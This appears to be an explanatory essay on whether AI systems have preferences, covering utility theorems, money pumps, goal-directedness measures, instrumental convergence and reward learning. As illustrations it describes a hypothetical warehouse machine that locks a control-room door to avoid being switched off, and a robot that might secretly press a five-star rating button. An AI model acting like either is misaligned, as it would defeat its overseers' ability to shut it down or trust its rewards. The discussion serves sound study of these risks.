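The argument relies on a *representation theorem*, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. A coin toss between tea and juice is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed coffee.

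In the usual notation, X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it prefers X or ranks the two equally. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. The theorem assumes four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two lotteries or treats them as tied | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
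| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that small enough chances of it stop mattering in proportion | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the ranking | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p between 0 and 1 |

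The theorem states that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function u always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the preferences fix everything else about it.

Continuity lets us find the numbers. Suppose a café customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice. Let u(tea) = 1 and u(juice) = 0. The waiter offers her either coffee for certain or a lottery between tea and juice, and keeps raising the chance of tea until she no longer minds whether she gets the coffee or the lottery. If this happens at 70 per cent, then u(coffee) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

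The theorem does not show that anyone obeys the axioms or that breaking them does harm, so Omohundro and Yudkowsky needed a further argument to apply it to capable machines.

### A money pump

A hypothetical software agent decides where to host a company's website. It prefers Madrid to Oslo, Dublin to Madrid and Oslo to Dublin, and it will pay $1 for each move to a city it prefers. These preferences are cyclic, so they violate transitivity. The agent starts in Oslo with $100, and a hosting firm offers it one move after another.

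| Move | Site is now in | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Oslo | $100 |
| Oslo to Madrid | Madrid | $99 |
| Madrid to Dublin | Dublin | $98 |
| Dublin to Oslo | Oslo | $97 |

Each round costs $3 and returns the site to Oslo, so after 33 rounds the agent has $1 left. Economists call this a *money pump*. An agent that ranked the three cities from best to worst would pay for at most two moves.

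In the full argument, an agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to a sure loss of this kind. Developers will work to make their machines competent and will drop those that waste resources, so the most capable machines will obey the axioms. By the theorem, those machines will act as if they were maximising expected utility. This reasoning doesn't rely on feelings, so if it works, it directly challenges the idea that a machine without feelings has no preferences.

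### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the conclusion is empty, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. The function has to cover whole histories, meaning everything that has happened so far, and not only how things turn out. Let h be a history and a an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

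Suppose a robot twitches left, twitches right or stays still each second, following a fixed list of random numbers. An observer can still describe it as maximising a score, by giving 1 point for each action the robot takes and 0 for any other. If the robot twitches left twice and then stays still, it scores 3, the highest possible total for three seconds. Each of the other 26 possible sequences differs in at least one action, so it scores 2 or less. If the robot breaks down in the fourth second, the observer only has to add that it gave the highest value to breaking down at that moment.

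The robot maximises this function perfectly, but an observer can write the function down only after finding out what the robot does, so it doesn't help predict the next twitch. The claim that a machine maximises a utility function is therefore consistent with any behaviour, and can't be used to predict what a capable machine will do.

The hosting agent's choices can be made consistent in the same way. Perhaps it values having the site in Madrid at noon, in Dublin at one o'clock and back in Oslo at two. It would then have a consistent ranking of histories, and would have spent $3 on a sequence of locations it wanted. Observers could also make the polite dinner guest's choices consistent by redescribing the fruit.

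A defender of the argument can restrict it to utility functions that score snapshots of the world, such as where the site is and how much money is left. No such function fits the hosting agent's trades if it also gives a higher score to having more money. But people care about how things come about as well as how they end. A chess player may want to win without cheating, and a snapshot of the final position does not show whether she cheated. So the defender has to explain why a machine would care only about results.

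Training might provide a reason to expect goal-directed machines. Developers often grade a system on its results, and a system that kept moving a website in circles would get poor grades. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons of this sort, but he argues that they come from facts about how people build machines and that the theorem adds nothing to them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that arguments like the money pump still matter because they imply a pressure towards goal-directedness. By this Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a pressure could arise because a system that already pursues some outcome would achieve more without its wasteful habits, and so has a reason to get rid of them. The twitching robot pursues nothing and has no such reason. The pressure can therefore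 make existing goals more consistent, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to have goals.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that a capable agent could also violate the completeness axiom without suffering a sure loss. For example, an agent might prefer a week in Rome with $50 to spend over the same week without the money, but have no preference between a week in Kyoto and either Rome holiday.

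Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from ranking Rome and Kyoto as equal, because if they were exactly tied, an extra $50 would make the agent prefer Rome. This agent still has no preference when the $50 is added, because the two cities are too different for it to compare so finely. No utility function can represent this gap. If equal utilities stand for having no preference, then Kyoto (B) must have the same utility as both Rome (A) and Rome with $50 (A-plus), so u(A) = u(B) = u(A-plus). But the agent prefers A-plus to A, so u(A-plus) must be higher than u(A).

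A dealer could apparently exploit this gap. The agent starts with A-plus (Rome and $50), and the dealer offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to swap B for A (Rome alone), and the agent may accept again. It now has Rome without the $50 it started with.

But the agent does not have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule that it never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, it therefore refuses A and goes to Kyoto. This does not go against its preferences, since it did not prefer Rome to Kyoto. Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices.

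An even simpler rule would be to accept a swap only for something the agent prefers to what it has. That also protects the $50 in this case, but it fails when the offers come in a different order. If the agent started with A and could swap it for B, then B for A-plus, it would refuse the first offer and miss the $50.

Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, holds that rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. On this view, having once held A-plus should not affect whether the agent now swaps Kyoto for Rome, and Thornley's rule breaks this principle. Thornley answers that the argument about AI needs a claim about what capable machines will do, regardless of what rationality requires of them. A machine that can avoid losses by remembering what it gave up has an obvious incentive to remember.

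Another reply is that an agent following the rule will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped Rome plus $50 for Kyoto and refused plain Rome, it acts like an agent that prefers Kyoto to Rome. But if it had started with Kyoto plus $50 and swapped that for Rome, it would have refused plain Kyoto, as if it preferred Rome. No single ranking of the holidays fits both cases. A ranking of whole histories would fit them, but Shah's construction also provides one for a twitching robot.

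Thornley also claimed that no theorem establishes the argument's premise that an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or risk a loss by its own standards. Shah thought this claim depended on an odd definition, since it is easy to prove that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it puts a price on every possible swap and cannot be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. An agent that puts a price on every swap also already has complete preferences.

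The holiday agent clearly prefers Rome with $50 to Rome without it, even though no utility function describes all its attitudes. The twitching robot fits a utility function perfectly but apparently has no preferences. Fitting a utility function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having preferences.

### Whether capable machines will avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales rejected each main step of the argument in 2023. One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some catastrophe, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because each penny removes a risk the agent cares about.

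Bales also doubts that capable machines will obey the other axioms. Guala's university committee had cyclic preferences because it decided by majority vote. Many company boards decide the same way and survive in fiercely competitive markets. Either the cycles rarely harm them or majority voting has benefits that offset the harm.

A money pump is a danger only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply what the agent wants. In practice, people usually exploit others in other ways. A fraudster with false documents can cheat an investor whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Developers might therefore protect a machine better by teaching it about fraud than by making its preferences satisfy the axioms.

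Obeying the axioms also has drawbacks. Working out which action has the highest expected utility soon becomes impractical for an agent that describes the world in detail, though it may find a good approximation. An agent with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to remove them from its successors. Suppose the hosting agent designs a new version of itself that ranks Dublin first, Madrid second and Oslo last. The new version would pay to move the site from Oslo to Dublin, but the old one prefers Oslo to Dublin, so it would regard this as paying to make things worse.

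Bales replaces the original conclusion with the weaker claim that competition may push capable machines to behave more like expected utility maximisers, especially when somebody is likely to exploit them. Even this claim is informative only to someone who knows roughly what the machine's utility function covers, since otherwise Shah's problem still applies. Asking what goals a machine's training is likely to produce may be a better way to predict its behaviour.

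### Fitting a description and having a preference

Even if a machine's choices obey all four axioms and its utility function is a sensible one about results, it does not follow that anything like that function operates inside the machine. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out that people could describe a bank's cash machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

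They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. Holmes now values putting Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he keeps acting in ways that protect her. Because his choices have not changed, the theorem still assigns him his old utility function, which no longer describes what he values.

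Interpretationists about desire would probably object that this is impossible, because somebody who reliably protects Adler must value her safety. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the objection relies on an assumption about how minds work that does not follow from the theorem. They doubt that real people's choices determine their beliefs and values so neatly. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Someone who looked only at their choices might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

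Researchers can sometimes test whether a utility function causes a machine's behaviour. Changing a weight in the scoring function of Samuel's checkers program changes its moves, so the function helps to produce them. The twitching robot's utility function exists only in the observer's notes, so changing it would not affect how the robot twitches.

The checkers program's score at least drives its decisions. Whether the score is also a preference depends on which of the theories of preference discussed earlier is right. If a preference is a state that motivates action, as Dietrich and List think, then a system can have preferences only if it has an internal state that drives its decisions, and a representation theorem cannot show that it has one.

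### Measuring goal-directedness

Shah's construction fits every system equally well, so researchers have looked for measures that distinguish purposeful behaviour from twitching. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view by measuring how much better people can predict a system's behaviour when they assume it has a goal.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right. It sees the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The researchers compare the real mouse with a family of imaginary ones, which pursue the cheese with varying skill but are otherwise as random as possible. An imaginary mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

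e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures its skill. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a very large β almost never misses. The best match for the real mouse has β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

The measure then scores two forecasts of the mouse's behaviour by the average logarithm of the probability each gave to what the mouse did. Assuming the mouse wants cheese gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Assuming it moves at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

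Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, which is appropriate because the unit of utility is arbitrary. A system also scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect, so by this measure a mouse cannot be goal-directed towards the weather. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because a long run of successes is stronger evidence of a goal than a single one. For ten choices between left and right, the maximum is 6.9.

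A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image programs, which make the same moves.

The measure works better for twitching. A robot that chooses each twitch at random scores 0 for every utility function, but one that follows a fixed list of twitches would get the highest possible score for a utility function that rewards that list. To avoid this, the observer has to decide beforehand which goals to consider, a difficulty summed up in the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

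Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use the ratio between a policy's probabilities under two ways of generating policies, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed ones. For example, one method might pick policies at random, while the other picks a goal at random and then finds the best policy for achieving it. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being generated by the first method and a 1 in 50 chance by the second, the ratio is 20. A high ratio suggests that the policy serves some goal, even if nobody knows which. The result depends on how the second method picks its goals.

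These measures treat the system as a black box. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined what happened inside a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the model navigate a two-dimensional grid with obstacles to reach a goal, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when the researchers changed a grid without making it harder. A system that had only memorised routes would probably have struggled with such changes.

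The researchers then analysed the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, even when better moves were available. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity shifted from information about the layout towards choosing the next move.

A poor move can come from a bad map or from a weak tendency to pursue the goal, and only the internal evidence helps to tell which. The study therefore addresses the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, though only in a very simple world. It is also better evidence that a goal inside the system guides its behaviour than a high behavioural score alone. But agreement between the map and the moves does not prove that the map caused them. To test that, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether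 the model changed its moves. The task also supplied the goal, so the study does not show that the model would prefer to reach that square without being asked.

### Whether a machine without wants is harmless

People sometimes argue that we need not fear machines because machines want nothing. In her 2018 interview, Boden said that robots will not take over, both because they won't be intelligent enough and because they won't want to.

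Omohundro argued that a machine can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because certain means are useful for almost any goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on help a machine whether its goal is to cure diseases or make paper clips. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

Suppose a warehouse machine searches for the plan that delivers the most parcels. It can deliver 100 in a day, but an engineer intends to switch it off at noon, after it has delivered 50. One plan it considers is to lock the door to the control room.

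| Plan | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 50 |
| Lock the control room door, then carry on | 100 |

The machine selects the second plan because it scores 100 and the first scores 50. The designers left the engineer's wishes out of the score. Nobody told the machine to resist the engineer, and it does not fear being switched off or enjoy delivering parcels.

The AI researcher Alex Turner proved mathematical results about how common it is for goals to give an agent an incentive to keep its options open. In a simple example, an agent must choose between a left corridor leading to one room and a right corridor leading to three, and will spend the rest of its time in the room it chooses. If the value of each room is drawn at random in the same way, the best of the four is on the right three times out of four. Under most goals, the agent therefore does better by taking the corridor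 that keeps more options open. Having money or staying switched on also keeps options open. However, people do not choose a machine's goals at random, so the proportion for real machines could be higher or lower.

Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue results, not to every system whose behaviour fits a utility function. Shah's twitching robot maximises its function perfectly, but it will never try to acquire resources, because none would help it twitch as its list specifies. A chess program pursues a result but considers only moves on the board, so it cannot choose to unplug its opponent's computer. The warehouse machine is dangerous because its model of the world includes the door and the engineer, its plans cover the whole day, and it can lock the door itself.

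Dung treats several of these abilities, including planning and efficacy, as separate dimensions of agency. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human intermediary. A language model that only produces text has little efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. Connecting it to tools gives it more. Dung's account does not require consciousness for any of these abilities.

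Even an agent with no interest in power can do damage by pursuing its task too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf for "blind goal-directedness", which roughly means continuing a task when the circumstances should have made them stop. A second language model judges each agent from its instructions, its reasoning and actions, and a text description of the screen at each step. It scores whether the agent showed a blind intention and, separately, whether the agent fully carried it out. The separate scores matter because an agent that tries to do something harmful may fail only because it lacks skill, and a more capable successor might succeed. Neither score requires knowing whether the agent feels anything.

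Even if Boden is right that machines have no wants, it does not follow that they are harmless. She conceded that machines might solve the problems people give them in ways that "don't suit us", and mentioned Google's fear that one of its driverless cars would kill a child, which a car could do without wanting anything.

Boden might answer that she was talking about a takeover, not accidents. It is reasonable to expect that a machine with no appetite for power will not seek power for its own sake, but the warehouse machine has no such appetite either, and it still locks the door because doing so delivers more parcels. A machine that controlled far more than a warehouse could do far more harm in the same way. Boden's remaining reason for confidence is her forecast that machines will not be intelligent enough, which concerns their abilities rather than what they want.

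## What a reward signal does and which preferences it can express

The warehouse machine used a score in its own program to compare plans, and so chose to lock the door. In most systems trained by reward, the score shapes behaviour during training, and the finished system may not contain it. Whether a reward works like a preference depends largely on whether the system uses the score to make decisions or is only trained with it.

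### How training by reward works

Suppose engineers are training a robot to sort rubbish on a conveyor belt. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image of the next item. Its policy turns the image into an action, such as dropping the item into the glass bin. The training procedure then assigns a reward, perhaps +1 for the right bin and −1 for the wrong one.

The procedure adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on. Later rewards usually count for less:

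G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If the robot's next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If γ is 0.5, the return is 1.25.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), people who train machines often treat the discount factor γ as a setting to tune, because a value below 1 keeps infinite sums of rewards finite and helps the calculations converge. The sorting robot's γ may therefore not reflect anyone's impatience, although to an economist γ looks like part of someone's preferences, namely how willing they are to wait.

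The engineers may write a rule that calculates the reward, or ask people to score the robot's work. Either way, the reward is a number that goes to the training procedure rather than to the robot. The training procedure is a separate program that uses the reward to change the numbers inside the policy, which are called weights.

### One update

A very simple policy has two actions and one weight for each, h₁ and h₂. The probability of the first action is:

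p₁ = e^h₁ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂)

Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot tries the first action and earns a reward r of 1. In a *policy-gradient* method, the procedure then changes the weights in whatever direction makes a rewarded action more likely. With a step size of 1, the update is:

h₁ becomes 0 + 1 × r × (1 − p₁) = 0.5

h₂ becomes 0 − 1 × r × p₂ = −0.5

The new probability of the first action is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73. A reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. If the robot tries the first action again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.82.

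The formula for p₁ contains h₁ and h₂ but not r. The reward changed the weights but was never an input to the policy, so the training procedure could delete it after the update. The same is true of most neural networks trained this way. A company usually sells the finished robot without the training procedure, and the robot keeps sorting without receiving any reward. However, some systems keep learning while people use them, and engineers can choose to feed past rewards into a policy as observations.

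Researchers often call the weights h₁ and h₂ "action preferences". They drive the system's decisions, but neither estimates what an action will lead to, and adding 1,000 to both would not change how the system chooses. The weights reflect which action training strengthened, which is one reason Alex Turner has argued against assuming that trained systems seek reward.

### Systems that search for reward

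Other systems keep a reward function and use it to choose actions. For example, a greenhouse controller might predict the temperature each action would produce and subtract one point for every degree that temperature is from a target.

| Action | Predicted temperature | Reward if the target is 22 | Reward if the target is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vent | 19 | −3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 23 | −1 | −5 |
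| Run the heater | 27 | −5 | −9 |

With a target of 22 degrees, the controller does nothing. If a gardener changes the target to 18, the controller opens the vent straight away. The reward function works much like a utility function here, because it ranks the outcomes and the ranking determines the choice.

Engineers could instead use the same reward function to train a policy that maps thermometer readings directly to actions. Changing the target after training would have no effect, because the policy doesn't use it. The gardener would have to retrain the policy. The two controllers might behave identically for years, until somebody changed the target.

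Many systems fall between these two designs. Like the simpler of the two delivery robots, they choose the action with the highest estimated return, and when the goal changes, their estimates stay out of date until the systems get more training.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. During a game, the program searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with the network's prediction, or with the actual result if the game is over at that position.

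If someone reversed the scores for finished games without retraining AlphaZero's network, the search would start to favour losing when close to checkmate. In the opening, it would still favour winning, because it almost never reaches the end of a game from there and relies on the network's old forecasts. The reward function and the learned forecasts therefore together serve as AlphaZero's utility function.

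### The reward hypothesis

The greenhouse controller's goal is easy to express as a reward function. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. For example, a reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze expresses the goal of getting out quickly.

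Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They ask when a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can reproduce those preferences. Their answer is that it can if and only if the preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. The utility of a history that begins with an event t and continues with h is then:

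u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, applies when the same event precedes two different histories. It requires the event to multiply the strength of the preference between those histories by a fixed factor, γ(t), between 0 and 1.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a woman goes to a concert, with a utility of 10, or a film, with a utility of 4. Before the toss, she has to choose which one will have a half-hour queue. Queueing has a reward of −1 and a factor of 1.

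- If the queue is for the concert, her expected utility is ½ × (−1 + 10) + ½ × 4 = 6.5.
- If the queue is for the film, it is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1 + 4) = 6.5.

The axiom requires her to be indifferent between these arrangements, however much she prefers concerts to films.

Under this axiom, an earlier event can weaken or cancel a preference, but can't reverse it. A man who likes variety breaks the axiom, because he prefers curry tonight if he ate pasta last night, and pasta if he ate curry. A Markov reward for tonight's dinner can't express this, because it can't depend on what he ate yesterday.

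Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences obey the other four axioms, a reward that depends on the whole history can always express them. This reward equals the change in utility that each new event brings. But calculating it may require a record of everything that has happened, which is impractical if the system runs for a long time.

The theorem also applies when a designer has the preferences and a machine maximises the reward, a case that Bowling and colleagues treat separately. If the designer's preferences obey all five axioms, some reward function expresses them. But a machine trained with that function does not necessarily have the same preferences.

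### Tasks that a simple reward cannot express

Earlier work had found specific tasks that no Markov reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to teach a task to a learner, Bob. Alice knows which policies she would accept, and she needs a reward function that gives each of them a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

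In one of their examples, Bob moves around a grid and Alice wants him to always move in the same direction, whichever direction he picks. The reward she gives him can depend only on his square and his move. Moving right from a given square is correct if Bob moves right everywhere else and wrong if he moves up everywhere else, but the reward has to be the same in both cases.

A grid of two squares is enough to show the problem in numbers. A robot shuttles between square A and square B, and lights a red or green lamp on each. Alice will accept either colour on A, provided that B gets the other colour. Suppose she tries these rewards:

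| Square | Red lamp | Green lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

Red on A and green on B earns 3 + 4 = 7 per round trip, the most possible. Green on A and red on B is equally acceptable to Alice but earns only 1 + 2 = 3. Using the same colour on both squares earns 5, whether red or green.

Changing the numbers would not help, because the two acceptable routines together use each number in the table once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable routines cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting gives one square more weight than the other but leaves the totals equal.

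The lamp task violates the axiom about time in the same way as the taste for variety at dinner, and memory again solves the problem. If the robot can observe which colour it used last, a reward of 1 for every change of colour expresses the task exactly.

Abel and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which Alice cares what Bob would do on a square he never reaches. Two policies that differ only on that square earn the same return under any reward function. People have preferences like this, such as wanting a friend who would stay loyal under a threat that never comes. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because they define goals as preferences about what actually happens.

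These failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random tasks at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment, which Alice would rarely have outside a simulation.

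### Preferences that need more than one number

Adding memory does not let a reward express every preference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* for assuming that reward maximisation captures all goals. A single number puts everything on one scale, so it can't express the view that happiness and justice are incomparable. It also can't represent the holiday agent that has no preference between Kyoto and either version of Rome. Some attitudes to risk also conflict with the independence axiom. Abel and his colleagues still value reward as a tool, but want designers to know what they give up by using it.

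They also criticise treating learning as a search that ends once the system finds a solution. A machine that never stopped learning would keep receiving rewards throughout its working life, which would make it a better candidate for having desires on the learning-based theory. That theory has trouble with systems whose training is over.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the goals of living things are often limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. One of their examples is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. A bird might want as many berries as possible, for instance, but accept at most a 1 per cent risk of death.

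| Plan | Expected berries | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Forage in the forest | 10 | 2% |
| Forage in the hedge | 6 | 1% |
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0% |

The bird prefers the hedge because the forest is too dangerous. Suppose a coin toss might keep the bird in the nest whichever place it chooses. The forest plan then yields 5 berries on average with a 1 per cent risk, and the hedge plan yields 3 berries with a 0.5 per cent risk. Both risks are within the budget, so the bird now prefers the forest. This reversal breaks the independence axiom, so no single reward function can express the bird's goal.

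Another example is a safety-first rule under which no benefit can make up for even the slightest extra chance of disaster. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such preferences in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. A penalty of a million points for a crash would not express this rule, because a car that could gain one point by hurrying would still accept any extra crash risk below one in a million. A larger penalty would lower that threshold but not remove it.

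Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a reward made of two numbers can express such preferences. The system first compares the chance of staying safe and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. A route that is 99.9 per cent safe and earns 5 points beats one that is 99.8 per cent safe and earns 500, but loses to one that is 99.9 per cent safe and earns 8. Few people would want a car to follow this rule strictly, since it would never drive if driving were even slightly riskier than staying parked. For many purposes, a large penalty may be closer to what people want.

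These results show limits on what one number can express, but they are not evidence that expressing the rest requires feeling. A program can compare two columns of numbers, or check a plan against a risk budget, as mechanically as it can maximise a sum.

### Different rewards for the same goal

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a reward function, but any that can be are expressible by many different reward functions. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. In their view, a reward function is likewise a notation whose meaning is a preference ordering over policies, so a single reward value, such as 7, means nothing by itself.

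For example, a coach might reward a runner for winning a race and add a point each time the runner beats the previous day's time by a minute. The extra points could change the best policy, because a runner who alternated between 30 and 29 minutes would earn a point every other day without getting any closer to winning. If the coach also subtracted a point whenever the runner was a minute slower, alternating would earn nothing overall.

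In 1999, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. An extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged if it has the form

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where Φ is any function that scores states. In the runner's case, Φ is minus the running time and γ is 1. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, give an example from chess of extra rewards that can change the best policy. The program gets 1 point for winning, 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen. It might then put off checkmate to collect more pieces.

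*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) assumes that an agent has preferences and derives both the reward and the discount factor from axioms about them. Engineers usually work in the opposite order, writing a reward function first and then finding out which behaviour it favours.

A reward function ranks all the policies a system could have, whereas training produces one policy, which may be far from the best. Engineers use the ranking to judge the system, but the system need not contain it, just as a learner driver need not have the examiner's marking scheme in their head.

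### Training on human ratings

For many tasks, such as giving tactful advice, nobody can write a suitable reward function. Developers of language models therefore often learn one from people's judgements, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters see two answers to the same question and say which is better. The developers then train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these judgements. A common formula is:

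probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 75 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be higher than B's by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the raters are evenly divided, the scores should be equal, even if every rater has a strong preference.

Group preferences can also be impossible to fit exactly. If three raters judged three answers as the university committee judged its three candidates, the first answer would beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first, each by two votes to one. Each answer would then need a score ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the one it beat, so the first would have to score higher than itself. The best fit gives all three the same score and loses the two-to-one majorities.

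Once the reward model is trained, it scores answers written by the language model. A procedure much like the sorting robot's update then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons.

Training a language model on raters' preferences in this way does not automatically give the model those preferences. A chef who learns from customers' ratings to use less salt may still prefer salty soup, may have come to prefer it less salty, or may not care either way. The ratings are evidence of the customers' tastes, so finding out which is true of the chef requires studying him.

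A finished assistant may not contain a ranking of answers. A separate reward model does the ranking, and the language model, which writes answers one piece at a time, may never compare two of them. Developers can combine the two by having the language model write ten answers and the reward model pick the best. The combined system searches for a high score, as the greenhouse controller does. Under the broad definition, it clearly decides which answer to give, but the standard it applies still comes from the raters.

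### Reward, utility, preference and felt satisfaction

A café could train a coffee-making robot using its customers' ratings as rewards. If a statistician gives higher numbers to the drinks a customer prefers, those numbers are utilities. The customer's ranking of a flat white above an espresso is a preference, and her enjoyment of the flat white is felt satisfaction. All four can exist without the robot preferring or feeling anything.

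| | Where it is | Its role in a decision | Whether it requires feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Usually in the training procedure, sometimes also in the finished system | Shapes later decisions by changing the weights, and drives a decision directly if the system searches with it | No |
| Utility | In an observer's description, or in a program that compares outcomes | Drives a decision only if the system uses it to choose | No |
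| Preference | In the person or system that has it | Drives decisions on most theories, but only describes them if preferences are just patterns of choice | Only on theories that tie preference to pleasure |
| Felt satisfaction | In a conscious being | Usually follows a decision, although the prospect of it may drive one | Yes, by definition |

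## Whether systems trained by reward come to want reward

Training could give the café's coffee-making robot a preference of its own, perhaps for good coffee, customers who finish their cups, or high ratings. A robot that preferred high ratings would want reward itself, and might press the five-star button when nobody was looking. The training procedure exists to increase reward, but that doesn't guarantee that the robot will want reward.

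### Turner's thesis

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that systems trained by reward will not, in general, come to value reward above all else. Turner also argued that a reward does not measure how good an outcome is. A reward changes the system that receives it, which Turner described as chiseling grooves into the system's thinking.

Turner's main example is someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These may include the thoughts that it will be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. None of them is about reward, so the diner becomes keener on evenings like this without becoming keener on reward. If the diner had been thinking about how pizza would activate their reward circuits, the reward would have strengthened that thought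 instead, and the diner would have moved a little closer to caring about reward for its own sake.

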